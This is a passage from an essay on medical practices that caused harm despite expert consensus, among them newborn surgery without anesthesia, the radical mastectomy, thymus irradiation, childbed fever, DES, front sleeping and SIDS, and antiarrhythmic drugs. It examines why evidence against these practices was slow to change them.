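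Another of the trials covered 36 newborns who had general surgery with or without the anesthetic gas halothane. Those who didn't receive it had more complications, including stomach bleeding, irregular heartbeats and poor circulation. With 16 and 36 babies, the trials were too small to show whether anesthesia saves lives. But if babies did better with stronger anesthesia, doctors had a reason to give it whether or not they believed newborns felt pain.

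Anand and Hickey's review, published in the same year as the fentanyl trial, rebutted the argument that newborns don't feel pain. Pain signals in adults also travel along nerve fibers with little or no myelin. Incomplete myelin only slows the signals, and they have a shorter distance to travel in newborns. The main pain pathways to the thalamus, the brain's relay station, are fully myelinated by 30 weeks of gestation, and the connections from there to the cortex by 37 weeks. Newborns have high levels of the body's natural painkillers, but dulling pain in adults takes 10,000 times the highest level ever recorded in newborns.

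The review also cited a randomized study in which 90 percent of newborns behaved differently for more than 22 hours after circumcision, compared with 16 percent of uncircumcised boys. In another trial, a local anesthetic prevented such changes. A simple reflex should end soon after the cut, so it can't easily explain a disturbance lasting most of a day. Anand and Hickey cautioned that none of their data could show whether newborns experience pain as older children and adults do.

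A trial published in 1992 compared two approaches to anesthesia in 45 newborns having heart surgery. Thirty received deep anesthesia with high doses of the opioid sufentanil, followed by a day of continuous opioids. The other fifteen received lighter anesthesia with halothane and morphine, then morphine and a sedative at intervals. None of the thirty died, but four of the fifteen did. If the treatments had been equally safe, all four deaths would have fallen in the smaller group by chance in only about 1 in 109 such trials. The babies under deep anesthesia also had fewer serious infections and clotting disorders.

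Both groups in that trial had some anesthesia, so it compared more anesthesia with less, and four deaths are little evidence for estimating how many lives the difference saves. Yuki and colleagues describe a later study of 40 infants and young children having heart surgery, which suggested that moderate doses of fentanyl controlled the stress response well enough and that much larger doses were unnecessary. By then, the high-dose technique had quickly become the standard of care, according to the anesthesia newsletter *Female infants may be more vulnerable to long-term consequences of pain*.

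Official policy changed in 1987, when the American Academy of Pediatrics, after the research and the publicity about cases such as Jeffrey Lawson's, declared that doctors could now give newborns anesthesia safely. Everyday practice took longer to change, at least for minor operations. In a 1993 survey of family doctors in Ontario, only about one in four of those who performed circumcisions used an anesthetic, and half still thought that anesthetics were unsafe for newborns.

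### The radical mastectomy

Surgeons who treated breast cancer never doubted that their patients suffered, but they too relied on a theory that made needless harm look like good care. William Halsted, of Johns Hopkins Hospital, developed the radical mastectomy in the 1880s. He believed that breast cancer spreads in an orderly way from a single point, through neighboring tissue and lymph vessels, and that the lymph nodes in the armpit hold it back for a time. He concluded that a surgeon who cut widely and early enough could remove all of it. Halsted took out the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the armpit nodes in one piece, to avoid cutting through the cancer and scattering it.

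Halsted's evidence was impressive for its time. In 1894 he reported that cancer had returned at the site of the operation in only 3 of 50 patients, whereas prominent European surgeons had seen it return there in more than half of theirs. Many women then came to surgeons with large, ulcerating tumors, so keeping the chest free of cancer was a real benefit. But local recurrence rates don't measure survival, and Halsted was comparing his patients with other surgeons' patients, who may have been sicker.

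The operation remained the usual treatment in the United States for most of a century. The oncologist Siddhartha Mukherjee, in his 2010 history of cancer, *The Emperor of All Maladies*, gives an estimate of 500,000 women who had it between 1891 and 1981. The surgery left them with a hollow chest, and often with a weak shoulder and a permanently swollen arm.

Many of these women later died of cancer in the bones, liver or lungs, far from the site of the operation. Surgeons could have taken this as a sign that the cancer had already spread through the blood before they operated, in which case a wider cut was pointless. But under Halsted's theory, they could explain the deaths by saying that the surgeon had operated too late or removed too little. In 1907 Halsted wrote that breast cancer was, in a broad sense, a local disease even when it extended from the skull to the knee. By the 1950s some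 surgeons had begun performing even larger operations that also removed lymph nodes from behind the breastbone.

In London in the 1920s and 1930s, Geoffrey Keynes treated breast cancer with radium and much smaller operations, and reported that his patients survived about as long as women who had radical surgery. Defenders of radical surgery could fairly reply that his patients might have had milder disease. But the same objection applied to their own results, which seemed to improve over the decades partly because women were coming to surgeons earlier, with smaller tumors.

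The rival theory came from Bernard Fisher, a surgeon in Pittsburgh. In animal experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, he and his colleagues found that cancer cells pass easily through lymph nodes and into the blood. Fisher concluded that breast cancer has often spread through the body by the time anyone finds it, so the extent of surgery makes little difference to survival. Leaving cancerous nodes in the armpit should cause more deaths if Halsted was right, but should hardly matter if Fisher was.

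Fisher tested this in a trial called B-04, run by a hospital network, the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP). Between 1971 and 1974 it enrolled 1,665 women whose results the researchers could follow. In 1,079 of them the armpit nodes felt normal, and the researchers randomly assigned these women to one of three treatments: a radical mastectomy, removal of the breast alone followed by radiation, or removal of the breast alone, with surgery on the nodes only if cancer later appeared there. The other 586 women had nodes that felt cancerous, and received either a radical mastectomy or removal of the breast with radiation.

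Fisher and colleagues published the 25-year results in 2002 and found no significant difference in survival within either set of women. Among those whose nodes felt normal, the death rate after removal of the breast alone was 1.03 times the rate after radical mastectomy, with a plausible range from 0.87 to 1.23. About 40 percent of the women in the radical mastectomy group turned out to have cancer in the nodes that surgeons removed. Because treatment was assigned at random, about 40 percent of the women who kept their nodes must have had it too. Yet only 68 of those 365 women, or 19 percent, later needed an operation for cancer in the armpit, and the 365 as a group lived about as long as the others.

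The trial excluded a large benefit from radical surgery but not a small one. Fisher's theory also turned out to be too simple. In 2005 an international group pooled many later trials and found that treatments that prevent cancer from returning in the breast or chest wall save about one life for every four recurrences they prevent. But neither result justified removing the chest muscles.

Before the trial's first results appeared in 1977, American surgeons had begun turning to a less extensive operation that spared those muscles. In surveys by the American College of Surgeons, the radical mastectomy fell from about half of breast cancer operations in 1972 to about 3 percent in 1981.

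### X-rays for a normal gland

The thymus, a gland behind the breastbone that helps build the immune system, is large in infancy and shrinks as people grow up. Nineteenth-century pathologists who examined babies that had died suddenly often found a thymus that seemed much too big. Some thought it had pressed on the windpipe. In 1889 Arnold Paltauf of Vienna described a more general constitutional weakness, with a large thymus as its main sign. Doctors later called it status lymphaticus and used it to explain unexpected deaths, including those of children under chloroform.

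The glands were normal. Pathologists had learned what size to expect from accurate measurements, but these came mainly from the bodies of people who had died after long illnesses, many of them poor and badly fed. Illness and hunger shrink the thymus, sometimes within days. A baby who had been well until death still had a full-sized gland, which looked enormous compared with the ones in the textbooks.

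Alfred Friedländer of Cincinnati treated a baby's thymus with X-rays in 1907, and the method spread through American hospitals over the next few decades. Doctors used it for babies with noisy breathing or spells of turning blue, and sometimes as a precaution for babies who had no symptoms but whose thymus cast a large shadow on an X-ray. Nobody has a reliable count of the babies treated, but researchers later identified 2,657 people in the area around Rochester, New York, who had received the treatment as infants between 1926 and 1957.

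The treatment appeared to work. Radiation shrinks the thymus, so the shadow on the next X-ray was smaller. Most babies outgrow noisy breathing without treatment, and most do not die suddenly, so nearly every family had a good result to report. Without a comparison group of similar untreated babies, doctors could not tell whether the treatment had helped.

Several pathologists examined the thymus glands of people who had been healthy until they died in accidents, and they did so quite early. J. August Hammar did this in Sweden. A British committee did it on a larger scale and reported in 1931 that it had found no evidence that status lymphaticus existed. American doctors kept irradiating infants for another two decades, partly because they could see no harm in it.

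The harm appeared years later in the thyroid, which lies in the neck close to the beam. In 1950 two New York doctors, Duffy and Fitzgerald, reported that about a third of 28 children with thyroid cancer had received X-ray treatment of the thymus as babies. The Rochester researchers, led by Roy Shore, compared the patients with their untreated brothers and sisters. By 1986 there had been 37 thyroid cancers among the 2,657 treated people and 5 among 4,833 siblings, or about 14 per thousand compared with 1 per thousand. Most people survive thyroid cancer, so fewer died than these figures might suggest. But the treatment could not have helped these babies, because nothing was wrong with their thymus glands.

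### How a theory hides its own failures

The likelihood ratio helps explain why so many able people missed these errors. A baby's cry during surgery is evidence of pain only if a baby in pain is more likely to cry than one who feels nothing. A doctor who thinks newborns cry by reflex will expect crying in both cases, so no amount of crying should change the doctor's mind. This reasoning is correct given its assumption, but nobody had good evidence that babies who felt nothing would cry. Similarly, a surgeon who followed Halsted expected some women to die of distant tumors whether the theory was right or wrong, because some would always come for treatment too late.

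The theories also determined what doctors measured. Surgeons counted recurrences near the scar, radiologists looked at the size of the gland's shadow, and anesthesiologists checked that a baby lay still and had a steady pulse. These results were real and gave quick feedback, so doctors got better at producing them. More skillful surgeons left less cancer in the chest and more skillful radiologists shrank the gland more reliably, but neither group learned from this whether their patients were better off.

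Ignoring an observation that conflicts with a theory is sometimes reasonable. A chemist whose experiment seems to create matter should suspect the scales before the law of conservation of mass, because that law has survived many tests that could have refuted it. Few people had tested Halsted's theory in this way before Fisher's trial, and the belief about newborns rested mainly on anatomy and pinprick experiments.

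The people who exposed these errors were also experts. Fisher was a surgeon, Anand was a pediatrician, and the members of the British committee knew as much about autopsies as the pathologists they contradicted. They needed their skill for this work, but they used it to measure outcomes that mattered whichever theory was true, such as survival or complications, or to recheck the measurements on which the theory rested, rather than to perform the treatment better.

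A shared error only partly explains why newborns were denied anesthesia. Some hospitals had been anesthetizing them for years while others paralyzed them instead, and the textbooks recommended anesthesia. Doctors therefore already disagreed about how to treat newborns, and had the patients they needed for a fair comparison, long before Anand made one.

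## Medical practices that outlived the evidence against them

The competence argument depends on experts stopping or changing course when they have evidence of danger. In three well-known cases, doctors had such evidence, at least some of it in print, and carried on for years. Doctors in Vienna infected women in labor, American doctors prescribed a useless and harmful hormone in pregnancy, and doctors in many countries advised parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep. These cases are famous partly because the delays were so long, so they are weak evidence of how long delays typically last and more useful for finding out what causes them.

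### Childbed fever in Vienna

Childbed fever, an infection that begins in the womb and spreads to the blood, killed many women who gave birth in nineteenth-century hospitals. The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. From about 1840, doctors and medical students staffed the First Clinic, and midwives and their pupils staffed the Second. A woman's clinic depended on the day she arrived, so assignment was almost random and the two groups of patients were very similar, but far more women died in the First Clinic than in the Second.

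Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor who became an assistant in the First Clinic in 1846, ruled out several explanations for the deaths. Bad air should have affected both clinics equally, and overcrowding was worse in the Second. Some people thought a priest frightened the patients by ringing a bell on his way to the dying, but deaths continued at the same rate after Semmelweis persuaded him to take another route in silence. Then a colleague, Jakob Kolletschka, died after a student cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed damage like that in women who had died of the fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students, who often came to the ward from dissecting corpses, carried "cadaveric matter" to the patients on their hands.

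The hospital's history fits this explanation. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, report that about 1 percent of mothers died there in the decades before 1823, when students practiced on leather models. The rate passed 7 percent in the year after the hospital replaced the models with corpses.

By June 1847 Semmelweis had everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution before entering the First Clinic. The death rates changed as follows.

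| Period | First Clinic | Second Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–1846 | 11.3% | about 4% |
| 1847 | 3.0% (June to December) | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

About 45 of the 3,556 women who gave birth in the First Clinic in 1848 died, whereas about 400 would have died at the old rate.

Semmelweis had powerful supporters, including Josef Skoda, Carl von Rokitansky and Ferdinand von Hebra, three of the leading medical scientists in Vienna, though the popular story makes him a lone genius driven to madness by arrogant doctors who refused to wash their hands. Alexander Gordon of Aberdeen had written in 1795 that doctors and midwives carried childbed fever from patient to patient, and by Semmelweis's time many British doctors treated it as contagious. Lynøe and colleagues add that many doctors elsewhere in Europe adopted chlorine washing even though they rejected Semmelweis's theory. Washing also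 remained the rule in the First Clinic after he left, at least in principle, but deaths there climbed to 9.1 percent in 1854. Semmelweis suspected that his successor, Carl Braun, had encouraged students to ignore the rule.

Some of the objections to Semmelweis's theory were reasonable when colleagues first raised them. Hebra announced the discovery in a journal editorial in late 1847, when the evidence was still fairly weak. That autumn the staff had examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb and then, without washing again, examined other women in labor, who caught childbed fever and died. Semmelweis then required the staff to wash between patients and widened his theory to include decaying matter from living people. But according to the article *Ignaz Semmelweis*, his supporters kept describing corpses as the only source, which gave his critics a reason to dismiss the theory.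 A doctor who had seen the fever where nobody dissected corpses was right to think the published theory was wrong.

Johann Klein, who ran the First Clinic, and Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, both attributed the improvement to natural variation. In 1841 alone, the clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from below 1 percent to above 22 percent. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, which reanalyzes the hospital's records, finds that the rate had dropped to 4.9 percent between November 1846 and March 1847, before anyone used chlorine. It then rose to 18 percent in April. The Second Clinic also had an unusually good year in 1847, although its midwives had not changed their methods. Seven better months in the First Clinic were therefore suggestive but not conclusive evidence that chlorine worked.

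The results for 1848 were much harder to explain away, because they covered a full year and the gap between the clinics had disappeared. But Semmelweis did not publish them until 1861, when he wrote that he had expected to "leave it to time to break a path for the truth". Lynøe and colleagues also found an apparent misprint in his figures for early 1847, which list 912 births in February instead of 312. This lowers the death rate before handwashing from 7.8 percent to 5.6 percent and makes the improvement look smaller. They think the error encouraged the skeptics, but it comes from a table in the 1861 book, so it may not have influenced the first reactions.

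Levy also argued that the trace of matter under a doctor's fingernails was too small to kill anyone. This objection would be sensible for an ordinary poison, whose effect depends on the dose. Bacteria multiply, but Semmelweis could not give that answer because he did not know that bacteria caused the disease. Still, Levy disputed the explanation but not the death rates, and a hospital could require handwashing without knowing why it worked.

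The response to Skoda's attempt to settle the matter is harder to defend. In 1848 he persuaded the medical faculty to set up a commission to examine the results. These included the results for women who had given birth in the street on the way to the hospital, who had died less often than patients in the First Clinic. Klein, whom the faculty had not chosen as a member, protested, and the ministry intervened before the commission could begin. Klein then refused to extend Semmelweis's appointment. Semmelweis tried to produce the fever in rabbits, but the second series of experiments gave unclear results. The professor who ran it advised him to continue the clinical trial, which he could not do without his post.

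Most doctors did not accept that they could carry the infection until Louis Pasteur, Robert Koch and others had shown in the 1860s and 1870s that microbes cause disease. Acceptance came about thirty years after the 1848 results, and closer to twenty after their publication.

### A hormone to prevent miscarriage

The English chemist Charles Dodds first made diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen, in 1938. *Are the Effects of DES Over?* recounts that he found it could prevent or end pregnancies in rats and rabbits, and that he warned it might cause cancer in women. DES nevertheless became a popular treatment for preventing miscarriage during the 1940s.

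The idea came from George and Olive Smith, two Harvard researchers who believed that some pregnancies failed because the mother had too little estrogen. They reported that women who took DES had fewer miscarriages, fewer premature births and less pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. But *Maternal exposure to diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy and increased breast cancer risk* points out that the Smiths did not choose their comparison group at random or conceal who was taking the drug. The women who took DES may have been healthier to begin with or received more attention from their doctors.

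William Dieckmann and his colleagues at the University of Chicago published a controlled trial of DES for preventing miscarriage in 1953. They gave DES to 840 pregnant women and identical-looking placebos to 806 others. The women on DES had no fewer miscarriages or premature births. Other researchers reanalyzed the data in 1978 and concluded that DES had made both more likely.

Doctors kept prescribing DES. *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter…*, a history of the drug, attributes this to the Smiths' theory, which was so widely accepted that doctors overlooked the trial. About 25,000 pregnant women a year still received DES between 1960 and 1970, according to *Revisiting Estrogen for the Treatment of Endocrine-Resistant Breast Cancer*. That is roughly 250,000 women treated after a good trial had found the drug useless. Estimates of the total number of women treated vary from 2 million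 to 10 million, partly because companies sold DES under many names and added it to some prenatal vitamins.

The trial had shown that DES did not work, and nobody in 1953 had followed the children of treated women into adulthood. A drug with no benefit was not worth even a small unknown risk. But doctors had no proof yet that DES was dangerous, and a doctor whose patient had already lost two pregnancies might have thought it worth trying anyway. Many such women later have a healthy baby without treatment, so the doctor would often have seen the drug apparently succeed.

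The harm from DES appeared in the daughters of women who had taken it during pregnancy. In the late 1960s doctors in Boston noticed a rare cancer of the vagina in several patients aged 15 to 22. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab* explains that vaginal cancer is uncommon at any age, mostly affects women over 50 and is usually of a different type. In April 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues published a study comparing eight young patients with 32 women of similar age born in the same hospitals. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, and none of the other 32 mothers had.

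Only about 1 in 750 exposed daughters develops this cancer, so most doctors who prescribed DES would never have seen a case, let alone connected it with a prescription some twenty years earlier. The Boston doctors noticed it because the disease was almost unknown in young women. If DES had caused the same number of extra cases of a common cancer, the doctors would probably have missed them. Researchers took decades longer to link DES to breast cancer in the daughters.

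In November 1971, about seven months after Herbst's paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told doctors not to give DES to pregnant women. Many accounts call this a ban, but the drug remained on sale for other purposes, such as treating advanced cancer. Doctors in some other countries gave it to pregnant women until the 1980s. The FDA's warning came 18 years after the Chicago trial.

### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

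Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby, usually during sleep. For much of the twentieth century, doctors unknowingly made it more common.

In the 1940s most parents in Britain and the United States put babies to sleep on their backs or sides. In 1944 Harold Abramson, a New York pathologist, noticed that two thirds of the babies who had supposedly suffocated in bed were lying face down, and the state began a campaign against that position. The next year the pediatrician Paul Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets or a rubber sheet and reported that only the rubber sheet lowered the oxygen in the air they breathed. The babies also moved if something obstructed their breathing. Woolley added that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty, and the campaign soon ended.

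Front sleeping then spread for reasons that sounded sensible. Benjamin Spock, whose *Baby and Child Care* was the best-known guide for parents, switched from recommending back sleeping in his 1955 edition to recommending front sleeping in 1956. He explained that a baby on its back was "more likely to choke on the vomitus" and might flatten one side of its head. Testing Treatments' *Advice on babies’ sleeping position* describes how front sleeping became standard in hospitals and how parents copied it at home. AIMS, a British maternity charity, traces the popularity of front sleeping in the Netherlands to a talk two pediatricians gave at a congress in Vienna in 1971. By 1986 the Dutch rate of sudden infant deaths had tripled.

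A 1953 book warned that babies should never sleep on their stomachs, and a 1966 book dismissed the practice as an American fashion. But neither these critics nor the people who recommended stomach sleeping had tested their advice.

Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, asked when doctors could have known that their advice on sleeping position was wrong. They read 83 books and pamphlets on baby care published since 1940. They also searched for every study that had compared the sleeping positions of babies who died of SIDS with those of healthy babies from the same community, and found 40. They added the studies one at a time in order of publication and recalculated the combined result at each step, which shows what a careful reviewer could have known in any given year.

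By 1970, two studies had compared the odds of SIDS by sleeping position. In their combined results, the odds were 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. The range of plausible values was wide, from 1.15 to 7.5, but excluded 1, the value for no difference. Books continued to recommend front sleeping until 1988, and Britain's national campaign for back sleeping, Back to Sleep, began in 1991.

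The evidence for the early date has weaknesses. One of the two studies compared the position in which dead babies were found with the position in which living babies usually slept, which is a different measure. The other study treated its own result as doubtful because it depended on which of those positions was used. When Gilbert and her colleagues compared front sleeping with all other positions together, the risk did not become statistically clear until 1986, after five studies. The delay in Britain was therefore 21 years counting from 1970, or 5 counting from 1986. They accept that the 1970 evidence might not have been enough to change the advice, but argue that it should have prompted more research.

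They also found that the harm was hard to see while doctors recommended front sleeping, because the families most likely to follow the advice were those whose babies already had a low risk, such as babies with better-off parents. This made front sleeping look safer than it was. In studies from before the advice changed, the odds of SIDS were about 3 times as high on the front as on the back. In later studies they were about 7 times as high, because by then the families who followed advice had switched to the back. Parents' memories may also have changed with the advice, which would exaggerate the difference between the earlier and later studies. If the true risk of front sleeping had been smaller, its popularity among low-risk families could have hidden the harm completely.

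Gilbert and her colleagues assumed that without the harmful advice, the SIDS rate in England and Wales would have been 0.6 per 1,000 births from 1974 onward, as it was in the year after the national campaign. On that assumption, 11,000 extra babies died by 1991. They estimated at least 50,000 such deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia.

They call the British figure crude, and it probably gives too much credit to sleeping position. Time magazine reported that the British campaign also warned parents against smoking and against keeping babies too hot. *International time trends in sudden unexpected infant death, 1969–2012* cautions that the success of such campaigns may have masked other changes that lowered the death rate. Treating all these deaths as preventable also assumes that a review in 1970 would have changed the advice promptly and that parents would have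 followed it. The history of DES is a reason to doubt that doctors would have acted so quickly.

The fall in SIDS deaths after the advice changed is nevertheless strong evidence that the advice mattered. Deaths fell by 50 to 70 percent in many countries, at different times but soon after each country's warning. The Dutch rate fell from 1.3 per 1,000 births in 1987 to 0.6 after a national campaign, according to *Time*. Högberg and Bergström's *Läkarråd ökade risken för plötslig spädbarnsdöd* reports that SIDS deaths in Sweden rose from 30 or 40 a year to about 125 as more babies were put to sleep on their fronts, then more than halved after the advice changed between 1992 and 1994. Any other cause of these declines would have to have appeared in each country at about the same time as the warning.

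The first correction was incomplete, because many books advised parents to lay babies on their sides, which later studies also found to be riskier than the back. In the United Kingdom the rate fell from 2 per 1,000 births in 1989 to 0.3, according to the Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026). *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites about 3,500 sleep-related infant deaths that still occur each year in the United States, from SIDS, accidental suffocation and undetermined causes. One in five American mothers still does not put her baby to sleep on its back.

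### Why the evidence was not enough

In the competence argument, *s* is the chance that people who find an error stop or repair it. In these cases, the people who found the error were seldom the ones who had to stop making it. Dieckmann knew by 1953 that DES did not work, but thousands of other doctors were prescribing it. Whether a profession abandons a practice therefore depends on how evidence spreads among its members, as well as on how responsible they are.

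Researchers often had evidence about front sleeping that no one had combined. A British team collected data on sleeping position between 1976 and 1979 and published them in 1988. An American team that studied 757 deaths in 1978 and 1979 published its results on position in 1992. Most researchers saw sleeping position as one possible factor among many and did not combine their figures with earlier ones. The first overview appeared in 1988. Scattered evidence also contributed to the delay in Vienna, where the best results stayed unpublished and Skoda's commission never met. It does not explain the delay over DES, because the Chicago trial was large and published, and a single reader could have understood it.

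Doctors are also reluctant to accept a result they cannot explain. Semmelweis had no convincing account of how so little matter could kill. The British surgeon Joseph Lister had an easier time two decades later, when he began using antiseptics to prevent infection after operations. By then Pasteur had proposed that microbes cause disease. Lister also sprayed antiseptic into the air above the wound, which suited doctors who still believed that bad air spread infection. With DES, by contrast, doctors had an appealing explanation for a benefit that did not exist.

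Waiting for an explanation can be reasonable when the evidence is weak, because a known mechanism makes it less likely that a result is due to chance. But the lack of an explanation is a poor reason to delay a precaution that is easy to take. Campaigns to put babies to sleep on their backs reduced deaths from SIDS, even though researchers still do not know its underlying cause.

Accepting Semmelweis's results also meant accepting that doctors had killed thousands of women, and that midwives were safer. Lynøe and colleagues think this was probably an important reason for the resistance, alongside objections to the theory and the premature publication of 1847. They note that Lister's spray directed attention to the air and away from the surgeon's hands. Guilt is a plausible explanation, but it is an inference about motives, since Klein and Levy gave scientific reasons for their resistance.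 Guilt is also unlikely to be the main reason for the delay over DES, because until 1971 doctors thought the drug was at worst useless.

In many cases nobody had a duty to act. When the Chicago trial appeared, American law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. So it was not clearly the FDA's responsibility to act against a drug that failed to prevent miscarriage. Congress changed the law in 1962, but the agency then had thousands of older drugs to review. The FDA was plainly responsible for safety, and it acted within months once Herbst had evidence of cancer. In Vienna, the people with authority used it to stop the inquiry, so giving people the power to act is not enough if their own work is in question.

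East Germany acted on front sleeping sooner than other countries. Its health service held regional conferences on infant deaths, which revealed a cluster of sudden deaths in nurseries that had started putting babies to sleep on their fronts. *Die Bauchlage und der plötzliche Kindstod* (2018) reports seven deaths. On May 15, 1972, the health ministry banned front sleeping for babies in public nurseries (Jorch, *Prävention des Plötzlichen Kindstodes*, 2010).

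Seven deaths without a comparison group are weak evidence, and a ministry that acts on so little will sometimes forbid something harmless. But wrongly forbidding front sleeping would have done almost no harm, because babies had traditionally slept on their backs. East Germany later had fewer sudden infant deaths than West Germany, although sleeping position may not be the only reason. Müller-Nordhorn, Hakimhashemi and colleagues (2025) examined whether whooping cough played a part, since most East German babies had been vaccinated against it and West German babies had not. West German doctors had promoted front sleeping since the early 1970s, and 40 to 60 percent of babies there came to sleep that way. Jorch writes that only a small circle of specialists knew about the East German rule. The wider German public first learned of the danger in 1991, from the tabloid *Bild*.

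## Harm that only controlled trials revealed, and how common it is

Doctors who prescribed DES after 1953 could have read the trial that found it useless. For some deadly treatments no such trial existed, and ordinary practice gave doctors little reason to want one, because some seriously ill patients died whatever their doctor did, the survivors came back grateful, and there were no untreated patients for comparison.

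### Counting the patients who were bled

Doctors bled the sick for more than two thousand years, and the most eminent were often the most enthusiastic. *Once upon a time, inflammation*, a history of treatments for inflammation, quotes Guy Patin, a seventeenth-century dean of the Paris medical school. Patin had bled his wife twelve times for pleurisy, his son twenty times for a fever and himself seven times, and he declared that no other remedy in the world worked so many miracles. He sincerely believed in bleeding, but he had no comparison group to show him whether it worked.

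In the 1830s Pierre Louis, a physician at the Pitié hospital in Paris, counted deaths to try to settle whether bleeding helped patients. A review from the period, *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, quotes his figures for pneumonia. Of 41 patients first bled during the first four days of the illness, 18 died (44 percent), compared with 9 of the 36 first bled later (25 percent). Louis called the result "frightful". He judged that the two groups did not differ enough in age, severity of disease or other treatments to matter, and concluded that bleeding had very little effect on the course of pneumonia.

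His figures are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Doctors had bled all 77 patients, so Louis was comparing early bleeding with late bleeding and could not tell how patients would have done without it. The comparison was also biased against early bleeding, because a patient who died on the third day could only have been in the early group, while everyone in the late group had survived the first four days. The numbers are also small enough that, if timing made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in ten. Louis did not give up bleeding, and his cautious conclusion was about as strong as the data allowed.

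Louis's method was new, and many doctors disliked it. *Medical and Physiological Commentaries*, a treatise of the time, called his scheme of counting "immeasurably over-rated". A second series of Louis's patients did better, and a reviewer in *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals* concluded that doctors were more successful the more vigorously they bled. Louis credited a different drug. Neither could prove the other wrong, because there was no unbled group for comparison. James Jackson of the Massachusetts General Hospital took up the idea more constructively, adding a comparison with patients in Boston when Louis's book appeared in English in 1836, according to a review of *Researches on the Effects of Bloodletting in Some Inflammatory Diseases*.

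### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

The heart drugs of the 1980s are harder for a defender of today's experts to dismiss than bloodletting, which predates modern science. Well-trained specialists prescribed these drugs on the basis of good physiology and with the approval of a strict regulator.

A heart attack damages the heart muscle, and many survivors then have extra, early beats in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. DeMets and Friedman write in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that survivors with these beats die at about four times the rate of other survivors. The extra beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that stops the heart from pumping and soon kills the patient. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats better than older drugs did, and patients tolerated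 them better. It therefore seemed that the new drugs would prevent sudden deaths.

Doctors were using the extra beats as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Surrogates save time. A portable heart monitor can show within days whether a drug suppresses extra beats, whereas showing that a drug prevents deaths takes years and thousands of patients. But extra beats might only be a sign of a badly damaged heart, and suppressing them would then leave the damage as it was. Even if the beats do cause some deaths, a drug that suppresses them may cause others, for example by setting off a worse rhythm. A surrogate is reliable only if it reflects all of the drug's effects on survival, and nobody had checked whether this one did.

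Flecainide reached the American market in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA had approved them for life-threatening rhythm disorders and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also gave them to patients whose rhythm disorders caused no symptoms. In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the Cleveland Clinic cardiologist Maloney (1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989. Maloney adds that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' known risk of causing dangerous rhythms.

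Not every expert accepted the reasoning. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarizes a history of the affair by the philosopher Bennett Holman. Bernard Lown was a prominent supporter of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, but he warned that only a minority of patients needed to have them suppressed. The FDA and the drug companies held a conference on whether a company had to show that its drug prevented deaths, or only that it suppressed extra beats. By Holman's account, most of the speakers favored the industry's position, the chairman had company support and cut off debate about the theory, and the conference decided that suppressing extra beats was enough. The FDA agreed, although some of its staff acknowledged that this would not guarantee a benefit. Leefmann assumes for the sake of argument that Holman is right, and others might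 interpret the motives differently. If Holman is right, cardiologists looked more united than they were, and doctors who trusted the consensus were partly trusting a marketing campaign.

An earlier warning had also gone unpublished. In an article for the James Lind Library, the British cardiologist John Hampton describes a trial of lorcainide, a drug of the same type, that he and his colleagues began in 1980. The drug reduced serious arrhythmias, as they had hoped, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. If lorcainide had no effect on survival, at least nine of the ten deaths would fall in the drug group in only about one in 120 such trials. The team saw no pattern in the causes of death and put the difference down to chance. They were following the sensible rule that a difference nobody planned to measure should only suggest a hypothesis for another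 study. But several journals rejected their paper, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993, so until then no other researcher could test the hypothesis.

Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* reports that the first systematic review of trials of such drugs, in 1983, found no evidence that they reduced deaths.

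### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) ran a large placebo-controlled trial, known as CAST, to test whether the drugs prevented deaths. Some cardiologists objected that it would be unethical to give a placebo to people at high risk of sudden death when effective drugs existed. The objection assumed what the trial was meant to test, since the drugs had been shown only to suppress extra heartbeats. Still, a doctor who believed that suppressing them saved lives would see the placebo as the dangerous option.

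The trial's planners largely shared that belief. They first chose a one-tailed statistical test, designed to detect benefit but not harm. Before the first patient enrolled, an independent safety board demanded stronger evidence of benefit and added an advisory threshold for harm. DeMets and Friedman write that the board did not expect to need this threshold.

According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, enrollment began in June 1987 at 27 centers, with a target of 4,400 patients. All had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms. A pilot study of about 500 patients had shown that the drugs suppressed the extra beats and had found no major toxicity, but it was too small to show an effect on deaths.

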